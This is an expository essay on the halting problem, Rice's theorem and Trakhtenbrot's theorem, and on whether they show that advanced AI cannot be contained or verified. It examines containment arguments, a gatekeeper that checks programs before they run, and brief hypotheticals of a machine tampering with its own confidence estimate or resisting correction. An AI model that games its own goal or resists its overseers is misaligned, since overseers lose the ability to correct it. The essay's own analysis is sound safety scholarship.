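Proving that a harder problem is unsolvable proves less, so Turing's theorem about circle-free machines is weaker than the halting theorem he is famous for. His theorem about printing is as strong as the halting theorem. Its proof could start from the harder problem only because Turing assumed that the printing checker was an ordinary program. The searcher, which contains the checker, was then also a program, so the checker had to work on it. A checker that was not a program would not be guaranteed to work on a searcher that contained it.

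### The halting proof, line by line

The proof in modern textbooks is shorter than anything in Turing's paper. Suppose that there is a program `halts(p, x)` that always gives the right answer, yes or no, to the question whether program `p` stops when its input is `x`. Then we can write this program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

The first line names the program and its input `p`, which is the text of some program. The second line uses the checker to test whether `p` would stop if its input were its own text. A program can run on its own text, just as a program that counts words can count the words in its own code. `contrary` then does the opposite of what `p` would do. If the checker returns yes, `contrary` goes into an endless loop on the third line. If the checker returns no, `contrary` goes to the last line and stops.

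Suppose we run `contrary` on its own text. The second line uses the checker to test whether `contrary` stops when run on its own text. If the checker returns yes, `contrary` loops forever. If it returns no, `contrary` stops at once. The checker is wrong in both cases, which contradicts our assumption that it is always right, so no such checker exists.

The proof applies however `halts` works, whether it is a neural network or runs a billion tests before answering. The proof assumes only that `halts` is a program that always answers and is always right.

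A real checker can avoid the contradiction if we drop one of these requirements, and the sensible one to drop is that it always answers. Suppose a checker is sound but sometimes gives no answer. When it is run on the version of `contrary` that contains it, it can't answer yes or no, since either answer would be wrong. It therefore gives no answer, and `contrary` waits on its second line forever. So we know that this program never stops, even though the checker inside it cannot establish that.

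### What waiting can and cannot establish

If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it until it stops. No checking program can confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never will. If one could, we could alternate its steps with those of the program being checked. Eventually either that program would halt or the checker would confirm that it never will, so we could decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

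Some programs that never stop are easy to detect. If a machine is ever in exactly the same state twice, with the same marks on the tape, the same position and the same rules to apply next, it will repeat itself for ever, and an observer who records every state will notice. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the difficulty lies with programs that run for ever without repeating a state, such as a search through larger and larger numbers.

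Even these programs are often easy to judge individually. A program that only adds 1 to a counter forever is never in the same state twice, but it clearly never stops. However, no method detects every program that never stops. Computing a deadline from the program's length and giving up when it passes doesn't work either, because for any such rule, some programs stop only after the deadline. The programs that run longest before stopping, among those of a given length, are called busy beavers.

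### One method for all programs

Each program, on each input, either stops or does not. The theorem shows that no single method gives the right answer in every case. Every checker fails on some program, such as its own `contrary`, but for any one program and input, some checker gives the right answer.

To see why, take the `contrary` for some sound checker. We have just shown that it never stops when run on its own text. We can add a line to the checker that recognises this program and answers "never stops", and the improved checker is still sound. But the improved checker is a different program, so it has its own `contrary`, which it cannot judge.

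Turing took much the same view. He considered the infinite sequence of digits in which the *n*th digit is 1 if *n* is the number of a circle-free machine and 0 if it isn't. No machine can print this sequence. But as far as he knew, people might be able to work out as many of its digits as they liked, "but not by a uniform process", and from time to time they would need an essentially new method to get further. He added in a footnote that although no general process can pick out the circle-free machines, one can often show that all the machines in a certain class are circle-free. In 1949 he proved that one particular program stops.

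Mathematicians can sometimes prove whether a particular program halts, even though no general method works for every program. Paulson imagines a program that looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, that is, positive whole numbers with *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* and *n* greater than 2. A general halting checker would have settled the theorem by examining this program, and Paulson thinks it obvious that mathematics cannot be so easy. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, without such a checker, that this particular search never ends.

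The Riemann hypothesis took longer to settle. It implies that the number of primes up to any point stays within a certain distance of an expected value, and one can write a program that stops if it ever finds a count outside that distance. From 1859 until 2026 nobody knew whether this program would stop. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, announced a proof of the hypothesis. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that it had passed the checks by the next day. The proof means that this program never stops, but the halting problem remains undecidable.

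Undecidability can apply to a single machine only when its input varies. Davis showed in 1958 that for some machines, no method can tell for every input whether the machine will stop. A universal machine is an example, because its input can be the description of any program. Suppose a paperclip machine reads a program from a card, runs it to the end, and only then starts making clips. No checker can tell for every card whether the machine will ever make a clip. The question is easy for a blank card or the card with the five-line counting program.

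### Gödel's theorem from the halting problem

The halting problem also yields a form of Gödel's first theorem, with no need to turn formulas into products of primes. Take a formal system F that is sound and can express statements such as "this program, run on this input, never stops". Suppose that F could prove every true statement of this kind. Then we could decide the halting problem by running the program and, at the same time, searching the proofs in F for one showing that the program never stops. If the program stops, we will see it stop. If it doesn't, we will find the proof, and we can believe it because F is sound. But no method decides the halting problem, so F fails to prove some true statement of this kind.

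Turing remarked in 1936 that if every formula or its negation had been provable, contrary to what Gödel had found, a search through all proofs would have solved the Entscheidungsproblem.

The argument so far shows only that F misses something. To find out what, we can put the search for proofs into a program like `contrary`:

```
await_proof(p):
    go through all the proofs in F, one by one
    if one proves "p, run on p, never stops":
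        stop
```

When `await_proof` runs on its own text, it searches for a proof in F that this run will never stop. If it found one, it would stop, and F would have proved something false, which cannot happen because F is sound. The search therefore goes on forever, so the statement "`await_proof`, run on its own text, never stops" is true, but F does not prove it. F does not prove the negation either, because the negation is false.

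Like Gödel's sentence G, the statement that this program never stops is true exactly when the system has no proof of it. The proof above assumes that F is sound, which is more than Gödel needed. If F contains enough arithmetic, consistency is enough for the main part. Suppose F proved that the program never stops. The program would find that proof and stop, and F could prove that it stops by going through the steps of the finished run. F would then have proved a statement and its negation. So if F is consistent, the program never stops and F cannot prove it.

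Every sound system F of this kind therefore has a specific program that never stops, although F cannot prove that it never stops. The program depends on the system, just as the program that a checker fails on depends on the checker. We know that the program never stops by reasoning from the soundness of F. If we add this fact to F as an axiom, the new system has a different program of the same kind, as with Gödel's G.

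If F cannot settle whether a program stops, the program never stops. When a program does stop, the record of its run yields a proof that it does, as with any single Goodstein sequence. So if a paperclip machine's program will finish on a fixed input, even Peano arithmetic can prove that it will. The proof may be as long as the run itself, in which case it is no use for predicting the outcome.

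## Which facts about a machine's behaviour can be checked

People may want to know more about a program than whether it stops. The owner of a paperclip machine may care more about whether it ever uses the wrong wire, or whether it will fill every order. There is no general checker for halting, and Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that almost none of the other such questions about a program's behaviour have one either.

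If some programs compute functions with a certain property and others compute functions without it, no program can decide for every program whether the function that program computes has the property.

A program's *function* specifies which output the program gives for each input, or that it gives none because it runs forever. Two programs with very different code can have the same function. A property of these functions is *trivial* if all of them have it or none do, so a checker for it only needs to give the same answer every time.

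### Why Rice's theorem is true

Suppose we want a checker that recognises the programs that double every input. An idle program, which runs for ever on every input, doubles nothing, so the checker must reject it. Now take any program `p` and any input `x`, and write this program:

```
mixed(n):
    run p on x and ignore the result
    return 2 * n
```

If `p` stops on `x`, `mixed` reaches its last line and doubles every input. If `p` never stops on `x`, `mixed` never reaches that line, whatever `n` is, and it computes the same function as the idle program. So the checker must accept `mixed` exactly when `p` stops on `x`. Writing `mixed` is mechanical and doesn't require running it, so a checker for doubling would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

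The same argument works for any non-trivial property, not just doubling. If the idle program lacks the property, we replace the last line with a program that has it. If the idle program has the property, such as never giving the output 7, we apply the argument to the opposite property, since swapping a checker's yes and no answers turns a checker for one into a checker for the other.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) says that the halting problem "contaminates many, many other problems". Rice studied the sets of numbers that programs list, and concluded that no general method can extract any information about such a set from the program that lists it. But he added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to traits such as being both intelligent and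 moral, and includes the same caution. Decidable properties are the exception, but it is still possible to settle particular cases.

### What the theorem covers

Rice's theorem is about behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program does. Gumbau Mezquita gives "has at most 100 states" as an example of a property outside its scope, which a checker can decide by counting the states. He thinks this is little help with AI, since safety concerns what a system does and not how its code looks. Safety does concern behaviour, but facts about the code can still be evidence of how a system will behave. For example, a program that contains no instruction for opening a safe, and has no way of getting one, will not open a safe.

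The theorem also doesn't cover time limits. The function a program computes doesn't determine whether it stops within 1,000 steps, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. The proof works only without a time limit, because `mixed` has to count as a doubling program even if `p` takes a century to stop.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence by a system's performance on a specified range of tasks. He argues from Rice's theorem that no program can reliably certify which systems have it, and that an AI cannot certify itself either. But his definition also sets limits on time, memory and other resources. Two programs can compute the same function while only one stays within those limits, so Rice's theorem does not apply directly to this definition.

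One might suspect that the trouble comes only from programs that sometimes never answer. Rice considered this too. If a program always answers, we can find its output for any one input by running it. But we may want to know whether 7 is among its outputs for *any* input, and that is still undecidable:

```
timed(n):
    run p on x for n steps
    if it has stopped: return 7
    otherwise: return 0
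```

This program always produces an output quickly, and it outputs 7 for some input exactly when `p` stops on `x`. So even if we know that a paperclip machine fills every order promptly, no general method can determine whether some order would make it use the wrong wire. Rice noted that the result holds even for programs whose loops all have limits fixed in advance.

Building the machine as a neural network does not avoid the theorem in principle. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version for the extensional, or behavioural, properties of idealised recurrent networks, which feed the results of each step into the next. The proof does not directly cover real networks, because their memory is limited.

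### Four meanings of completing a task

"The machine pursues its task to completion" sounds like a single behavioural property, but it can mean at least four things:

- *It finishes once.* On a given order, there is a step by which the machine has made its 32 clips and stopped.
- *It never abandons the task.* At no step does the machine do anything on a list of forbidden actions, such as melting down finished clips or switching itself off at clip 19.
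- *It answers every request.* For every order that anyone could place, there is a step by which the machine has filled it.
- *It produces for ever.* For every number, there is a step by which the machine has made that many clips.

A machine can do some of these without the others. A machine that sits idle with a full spool of wire never abandons its task in this sense, but it doesn't finish either. The counting machine finishes, so it doesn't produce for ever. A machine that fills small orders but gets stuck on any order above 500 clips finishes many times without answering every request.

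Computer scientists sort such requirements into safety properties, which require that something never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens or keeps happening. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defined it formally. The paper treats a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state for ever.

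Every run that violates a safety property contains a point after which nothing could undo the violation. Once the machine has melted down a finished clip, for example, it has broken the rule against doing so, whatever happens next. With a liveness property, some continuation would still satisfy the requirement no matter what has happened so far. The continuation can be any sequence of states, including one that this machine would never follow. So a machine that has jammed for good at clip 19 will never make 32 clips, but at every moment some continuation of its run would include a 32nd clip.

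Never abandoning the task is thus a safety property, and the other three are liveness properties. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "makes 32 clips by noon" is a safety property because a run that reaches noon with 31 clips has failed, and nothing it does later can change that. The online encyclopedia WordDisk notes that the version with a deadline is likely to be harder to prove, since the proof has to account for the time each part of the work takes.

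Many ordinary requirements combine the two. "Makes exactly 32 clips" consists of a safety property, never making a 33rd, and a liveness property, eventually making at least 32. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on runs splits in this way. The safety part is that the run never reaches a point where the requirement can no longer be met. The liveness part is that the run either meets the requirement or reaches such a point. A run with both properties therefore meets the requirement. The second part is a liveness property because a run can always still satisfy it. At any moment, either some continuation meets the requirement or the run has already reached a point where none can.

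### What evidence can confirm

Alpern and Schneider's definitions apply to single runs, but a checker has to judge a whole program, which may run differently on each input. Pérez-Acle studied this problem in a setting where an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. Every verdict must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check, and he shows that such evidence is available for exactly the confirmable questions.

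If a program breaks the rule that it must never open a safe, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running the program up to the step at which the safe opens. Compliance is harder to confirm. A program that tries to solve a puzzle and then opens the safe complies exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so confirming compliance in every case would mean confirming, for every program that never stops, that it never stops. Pérez-Acle also gives a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It complies exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

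The requirement to answer every request is worse, because the gatekeeper can confirm neither compliance nor violation in general. Pérez-Acle proves this with two reductions, each starting from an arbitrary program `p` and input `x`. Here is the one for compliance:

```
answer_a(n):
    run p on x for n steps
    if it has stopped: loop for ever
    otherwise: return 0
```

The number `n` is the request. If `p` never stops on `x`, this program answers every request. If `p` stops at step 500, the program answers requests 0 to 499 and none after that. So the program complies exactly when `p` never stops on `x`. A method that could confirm every compliant program could also confirm every case where a program never stops on its input, and as we saw with halting, no method can do that.

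For violations, Pérez-Acle uses an even simpler program:

```
answer_b(n):
    run p on x until it stops
    return 0
```

This program eventually answers every request if `p` stops, and answers none if `p` never stops. The program therefore violates the requirement exactly when `p` never stops, so no method can confirm every violation either.

Pérez-Acle found the same double failure for confidentiality. A program receives one of two secret memos and publishes a report, which must be the same for both memos if the secret is to be kept. The observer sees what the program publishes but has no clock, and cannot tell whether a silent program has stopped. A program that publishes the secret only after `p` stops keeps it exactly when `p` never stops. A second program publishes a 0 immediately for one memo, but only after `p` stops for the other. This program leaks the secret exactly when `p` never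 stops, because then one report contains a 0 and the other stays empty.

He relates these results to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. The clause on inaction is harder to certify than the ban on injury because it creates a duty to do something, like the duty to answer every request.

### "Finished" and "will always finish"

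All these cases follow one pattern, which Pérez-Acle describes for requirements that depend only on a program's visible actions and answers. Evidence can confirm every program of a certain kind, such as those that comply with a requirement or those that violate it, exactly when some program can list a suitable set of finite records of behaviour. The behaviour of every program of that kind must include at least one of the records, and the behaviour of any other program must include none. A record may cover several inputs, but only finitely many, with finitely many events for each.

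A kind of program can fail this test in two ways. A program may stop belonging to the kind when it does something more, as when a program that has kept the safe shut opens it. Or no finite part of a program's behaviour may be enough to make it belong, as with programs that answer infinitely many requests.

A log can show that the machine finished this order. Once it records 32 clips and then a stop, nothing that happens later can change that. No log can show that the machine will never finish the order, because a machine that has made no clips so far may still make them. If a machine is supposed to produce for ever, no log can establish either success or failure, for the same reasons as with Turing's circle-free machines.

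"The machine will always finish" can't be confirmed by watching the machine, but for a different reason from "the machine will never finish this order". It covers every possible order, and a log covers only some of them. With `answer_a`, a tester who tried the first 500 requests would see them all finish. If the machine accepts only orders from 1 to 500, a tester can run all of them and, if they all finish, confirm the claim. If one never finishes, the tester will wait forever.

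A proof can establish more than a log because it can use the code. For example, the code of a program that immediately returns 0 shows that the program will answer every request. Pérez-Acle's result is consistent with such proofs for particular machines, but it rules out any method, whether based on logs or proofs, that confirms every compliant program and never approves a noncompliant one.

Any sound method for certifying that programs never open the safe fails to certify infinitely many programs that never open it. Pérez-Acle constructs one such program, similar to the earlier `await_proof`. It searches for a certificate that it never opens the safe, and would open the safe if it found one, so no sound method certifies it and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates, so the programs a method misses need not be enormous.

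He concludes that a rule should, where possible, require something that a program visibly does, rather than something that it never does or always eventually does. "Sends a signed report before acting" is such a rule, because a finite record can show that the program has complied and nothing later can undo it. Similarly, one could require a paperclip machine to weigh its first clip before making a second. Such a rule helps only where a visible act is a good enough substitute for what we care about, so this one does not replace the rule against melting down clips.

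### One search or a search for every request

All four requirements have short, exact definitions, but the definitions differ in how much searching they involve. Logicians use this difference to arrange questions in levels, called the *arithmetical hierarchy*.

| Requirement | Type | Can evidence confirm every success? | Can evidence confirm every failure? | Form of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
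| Finishes once | Liveness | Yes | No | There is a step at which it has finished |
| Never abandons the task | Safety | No | Yes | At every step, it has not abandoned the task |
| Answers every request | Liveness | No | No | For every request, there is a step at which it has answered |
| Produces for ever | Liveness | No | No | For every number, there is a step by which it has made that many clips |

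Finishing once and never abandoning the task are on the first level, and each calls for a single search through the steps of a run. Finding the final step shows that the machine has finished, and finding a forbidden step shows that it has abandoned the task. Not all liveness properties can be confirmed this way. Finishing once and answering every request are both liveness properties, but we can confirm only the first by finding a single step.

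Whether a machine answers every request is a question on the second level, because checking it requires a separate search for each of infinitely many requests. Whether a machine keeps producing output forever has the same form, so it is on this level too.

Pérez-Acle proves that the two-part definition of answering every request has no simpler equivalent. Any question of the form "for every *n*, is there an *m* such that ...?", where a program can check the condition for any given *n* and *m*, translates into a question about whether some program answers every request. For example, suppose a program responds to request *n* by searching for a pair of twin primes above *n* and returns 0 once it finds one. It answers every request exactly when there are infinitely many twin primes.

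With a halting checker, we could settle both questions on the first level. For example, to find out whether a machine ever abandons its task, we could check whether a copy modified to halt only when it abandons the task ever halts. But we still could not decide whether a machine answers every request, just as we could not decide circle-freeness. We could confirm every violation of this requirement but not every case of compliance, as with a prohibition when we have no halting checker. To decide every case, we would need a stronger checker that decides whether programs that use a halting checker halt.

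### Always one more test to run

Bostrom's re-testing machine also runs for ever, but for a reason unrelated to these levels. It keeps testing the 32 clips it has made because each test slightly raises its estimate of the probability that it has achieved its goal.

Suppose the machine initially assigns a 1% probability to a fault in the batch, and each test independently has a 50% chance of missing a fault. After one test finds no fault, the probability falls to about 0.5%, and after four such tests it is about 0.06%. It keeps falling but never reaches zero. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* stated the general rule that finite evidence cannot take someone who reasons by the laws of probability from partial confidence to certainty. Another pointed out that the problem is not limited to physical objects, since a machine that has to calculate π to ten decimal places could check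 its working for ever in case it had made a mistake.

If tests carry no penalty and the machine has nothing else to do, another test always has a higher expected value than stopping. We can therefore prove that the machine will keep testing forever. This differs from undecidability, which arises when one method has to work for every program, because the proof only has to cover this one program.

Changing the goal is enough to make the machine stop. With the same clips and tests, a machine whose goal is only to reach a probability of 0.999 would halt after the fourth successful test, even though the halting problem is still undecidable. Penalising each test would also work, as a commenter suggested. Suppose that the penalty for each test equals the value of a one in 10,000 chance of achieving the goal, and that the machine can repair any fault it finds. After six successful tests, the chance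 that a seventh would find a fault is about 0.8 in 10,000, so a machine that weighs the penalty against the benefit would stop there.

A confidence threshold only works if testing can raise the machine's confidence that far. One commenter thought that a machine would mainly be uncertain about what its user meant by a paperclip, which no number of photographs of the clips would settle. If the machine assigns a 1% probability to the user having wanted a different kind of clip, and tests can't change that, its confidence can never rise above 99%. With a threshold of 99.9%, it would never stop testing. The commenter's solution was that any reasonably good machine would ask the user.

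It also matters whether the threshold is a line in the program, as in the threshold machine, or part of the goal. If the machine's goal were to assign a high probability to the clips being good, it could achieve this by tampering with its own estimate, without testing anything. A commenter on the puzzle raised this objection to putting the threshold into the goal. To guarantee that the threshold machine will stop for the right reason, we must therefore assume at least that its tests can raise the probability to 0.999 and that the probability changes only in response to evidence about the clips.

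## The argument that no AI can be guaranteed, premise by premise

No general method can tell which programs will finish their task or avoid doing harm. Several writers have concluded from this that nobody can guarantee how an advanced AI will behave. They rarely spell out every step, but the argument needs something like this:

1. A sufficiently general AI can run any program.
2. No method can tell, for every program, whether it will complete its task or do harm.
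3. A guarantee about the AI would require such a method.
4. Therefore nobody can guarantee that the AI will complete its task, or that it will do no harm.

### Harm and unfinished tasks

Most published versions of the argument are about harm. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) starts from the question of whether a given piece of code in a program will ever run. No algorithm can answer this for every program, which matters if the code fires a weapon. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives a commercial example: no analysis of behaviour can determine, for every program that could serve as a customer-service agent, whether it stays within its refund limit.

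A few authors apply the argument to whether a machine will finish a task. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) takes the halting problem to mean that, for certain problems, the only way to learn whether a machine will find a solution is to run it. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) treats an agent and its environment as one system, and notes that it can be undecidable whether that system will ever meet a given condition. The condition could be that the agent has reached its goal.

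Majumdar considers an AI that could solve any problem. The halting problem would be among them, so no such AI can exist. If we restrict the problems to ones that a machine can solve, then in his view the restriction alone defines what the AI can do, and the word "universal" adds nothing. This is a sound point about what an AI can do, but it doesn't address guarantees about its behaviour. A machine that cannot solve the halting problem may still be certain to make 32 paperclips. Running a program is also not always the only way to find out what it will do. For example, we know from the proof of Fermat's last theorem that a program searching for a counterexample will never find one.

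### HaltHarm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues set out the argument most fully in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the machine requires two functions. `Harm(R, D)` returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. `Control(R, D)` lets R run if `Harm` returns "false" and disables it otherwise.

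To show that no program can compute `Harm`, they take any Turing machine T with any input I and construct this program:

```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

They reason that running T hurts nobody, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. The program therefore harms humans exactly when T stops on I, so a program that computed `Harm` would decide the halting problem. The version about finishing a task works the same way. If we replace `harm_humans()` with instructions for making 32 clips and stopping, the program finishes its task exactly when T stops.

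So far this is a theorem about all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that, because R and D are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, D must include every input such a machine could receive, and R's language must contain at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

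They expect the reply that engineers already prove things about programs. They say such proofs are available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, and that restricting the class "cannot be useful" for containing a superintelligence. A superintelligence would run a program written in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They think machines can't help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change without these features.

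The paper's claims are more careful than its title. The authors note that the halting theorem does not make every program unpredictable, and that a practical checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. They add that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet we are confident enough to use phones every day. The authors doubt that we could be as confident about a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle this.

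### Being able to run any program

CSER objects to the argument because a universal machine can run any program but won't necessarily run arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper is also a universal machine, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, and we would hardly call them unpredictable in principle. Engineers could likewise build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER doubts that a system that systematically ran arbitrary subroutines should be called superintelligent, since a clever system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help with its problem.

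Even a machine that runs every program it is given may be harmless. The `halt_harm` proof depends on this, because if running T could hurt someone, the program might do harm before it reached its second instruction, and the proof would fail. The proof therefore assumes a universal machine that simulates T in isolation and never harms anyone. Universality is a problem only if a harmful action can follow an arbitrary computation.

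Suppose the paperclip machine that reads programs from cards does whatever they specify, including melting down finished clips. No checker can sort all the cards into safe and unsafe ones. But we still know that the machine itself is unsafe, because a card with the single instruction "melt the clips" makes it melt them.

We can also make this machine safe without sorting the cards, by having it refuse the melting instruction whenever a program reaches it, and the machine would still be universal. `Control` is impossible because its task is harder. It must decide whether to run a program before the program starts, and it must let every harmless program run.

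In practice, an engineer can't prevent harm by blocking a single instruction, because an AI with an email account might do harm through a long series of messages that each look innocent. This serious difficulty comes from the problem of defining and recognising harm, which we would still have if the halting problem were decidable. Alfonseca and colleagues set it aside in their theorem by supposing that someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language.

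### Traits that Rice's theorem does not cover

The premise that no method works for every program is true of halting, and Rice's theorem extends it to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes. The physicist Matthew Fox argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not cover many of the traits we care about.

Fox's main example is speed. If a chatbot took a year to answer each question, we might not call it intelligent, however good the answers were. A self-driving bus may have less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. If it always deliberates too long, he would not call it moral, whatever it would eventually have chosen. Containment may also depend on more than a program's answers. A program could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, and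 anyone watching the memory would learn the secret.

In each case, two programs can compute the same function while only one has the trait, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, but thinks the question is open under a better definition.

He is right about Rice's theorem but, as he also notes, a trait the theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable. Time limits often don't help. The program `timed` showed that no method can determine for every program whether it always answers promptly and never outputs 7. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* also shows that whether a piece of code will ever run is undecidable, even for programs whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of their input.

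The `halt_harm` proof doesn't need Rice's theorem either, since it reduces the halting problem directly to the question of harm. Fox's objection therefore shows that Rice's theorem can't be cited for every trait, but it doesn't refute the premise for plain questions such as whether a machine will ever melt down a clip.

### From all machines to one machine

The argument fails at the premise that a guarantee requires a general method. A guarantee is a proof about one machine, and the theorems rule out only a method that works for every machine. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. It also gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. If every guarantee required a general method, nobody could guarantee what this program or the five-line counting machine will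 do.

CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This seems too strong, since the twin-prime program is short and was not designed to be unpredictable, yet nobody knows whether it will print for ever. But the objection does not depend on this claim.

The paper's defence is that proofs about restricted classes of programs are useless at the scale of a superintelligence. That may be true, but it does not follow from the theorem. A program in a Turing-complete language can be as simple as the counting machine. An input as complex as the world does not rule out a proof either, because one proof can cover every input. If we give the counting machine a camera and let it store the pictures without using them, it will still finish, no matter what the camera sees. It is harder to prove things about a machine that acts on what it sees,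 and how much harder is an engineering question.

Alfonseca and colleagues try to illustrate the difficulty using busy beavers. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines were thought to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. They thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine, with vastly more states, would be harder still. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all the remaining five-state machines and confirmed that, of those that stop, the champion found in 1989 runs the longest, at 47,176,870 steps. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a machine that only prints a long novel needs a great many states but obviously stops.

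A guarantee requires a verdict only on the programs we want to run. Pérez-Acle makes this precise for his gatekeeper, which needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. For a paperclip factory, the list might contain the counting machine and a few hundred variants, each with a proof. The gatekeeper would reject many harmless programs that are not on the list, but the factory could manage without them.

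### Every finite computer at once

Gumbau Mezquita tries to close the gap by showing that every way of verifying an AI must fail. He argues that a verifier covers either an unlimited range of situations or a limited one. If the range is unlimited, he says, Rice's and Gödel's theorems prevent verification. If it is limited, he appeals to a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

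Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with relations between them. For example, the objects could be the squares of a tape and the moments of a run, and the relation could be which symbol is on which square at which moment.

The proof is again a reduction from the halting problem. For any machine, we can write a sentence that describes a completed run, in which the machine begins in its starting state, follows its rules at every step, and eventually halts. If the machine does halt, its run fits into a finite grid of squares and moments, and the sentence is true in that structure. If it never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures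 would therefore confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never halts, which no program can do.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could, in principle, settle whether one fixed finite system is safe. But he argues that no method can certify safety across all possible hardware, and that an AI that keeps changing would need such a method because nobody knows which configuration it will have next.

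But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Turing's, does not rule out proofs of individual cases. No program can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, yet many of these sentences are easy to prove. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 will reach 32 on any computer with enough memory to hold the number.

The same is true of an unlimited range of situations. Suppose the counting machine reads the number of clips from an order form instead of always making 32. There are infinitely many possible orders, but a proof by induction shows that the machine fills every one if `make_clip()` always works. The division into unlimited and limited ranges leaves out this proof because it is based on a verifier that has to work for every machine.

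Gumbau Mezquita shows that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast all at once. A verifier can still be infallible and fast if it sometimes gives no verdict, and he lists several containment methods that involve a similar trade-off.

### Broader claims of impossibility

Other authors make wider claims with less mathematics. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the AI control problem is unsolvable, and that we can hope for safer AI but never "100% Safe AI". He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, reasoning that if we could control that, we could control anything simpler.

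This is true, but a milder case may be controllable even if the worst case isn't. Yampolskiy agrees that we can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe from its source code, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. He predicts, but doesn't prove, that progress will eventually force us to deal with the worst case. He also quotes a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it.

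*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys more than 40 such results. It treats the containment theorem and the impossibility of verifying all software as corollaries of Rice's theorem, and concludes that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of safety. Its second reason is that an AI is part of a physical world whose axioms we don't know. This is correct, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's or Turing's results and applies equally to a bridge. Any proof about a physical object rests on assumptions about how matter behaves, and a guarantee in the sense used here states those assumptions.

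Brcic and Yampolskiy also make large concessions in the survey. They think that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They report that Yampolskiy's proof of uncontrollability works only in "degenerate conditions", where orders refer to themselves, and that it would also show that nobody can control themselves or anyone else.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses the order "Disobey this order". A machine that obeys it also disobeys it, and vice versa. Haider likens such orders to Gödel's unprovable statements and infers that explicit control of an AI is flawed from the start. The example shows that no machine can carry out every order that can be put into words. But a machine that can't carry out a contradictory order may still be able to carry out one like "make 32 paperclips".

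Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. We can have the second ability without the first. If a paperclip machine picks the colour of each clip with a random device, nobody can predict the colours, but it is easy to prove that the machine will make 32 clips and never melt one down. Haider also discusses the difficulty of writing morality down as rules and the possibility that an AI will resist correction. Both are reasons for concern, but neither depends on the incompleteness or halting theorems.

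### Machines that rewrite themselves

The strongest defence of the argument is that an advanced AI will not remain one particular program. We may have a proof about the program we switched on, but if it rewrites itself, it may become one that nobody has examined. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) notes that even without rewriting, a model guaranteed to halt can lose that guarantee when someone runs it in a loop as an agent.

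Gumbau Mezquita's theorem concerns a property such as "fills every order" and a rule that turns any program into a successor. What the successor does must depend only on what the current program does, not on how its code is written. The rule must also be disruptive, which means that it turns at least one program with the property into one without it, and that an idle program, which lacks the property, has a successor that also lacks it. Under these conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its successor either both have the property or both lack it. He explains that this is Rice's theorem again, applied to the effect of the rule.

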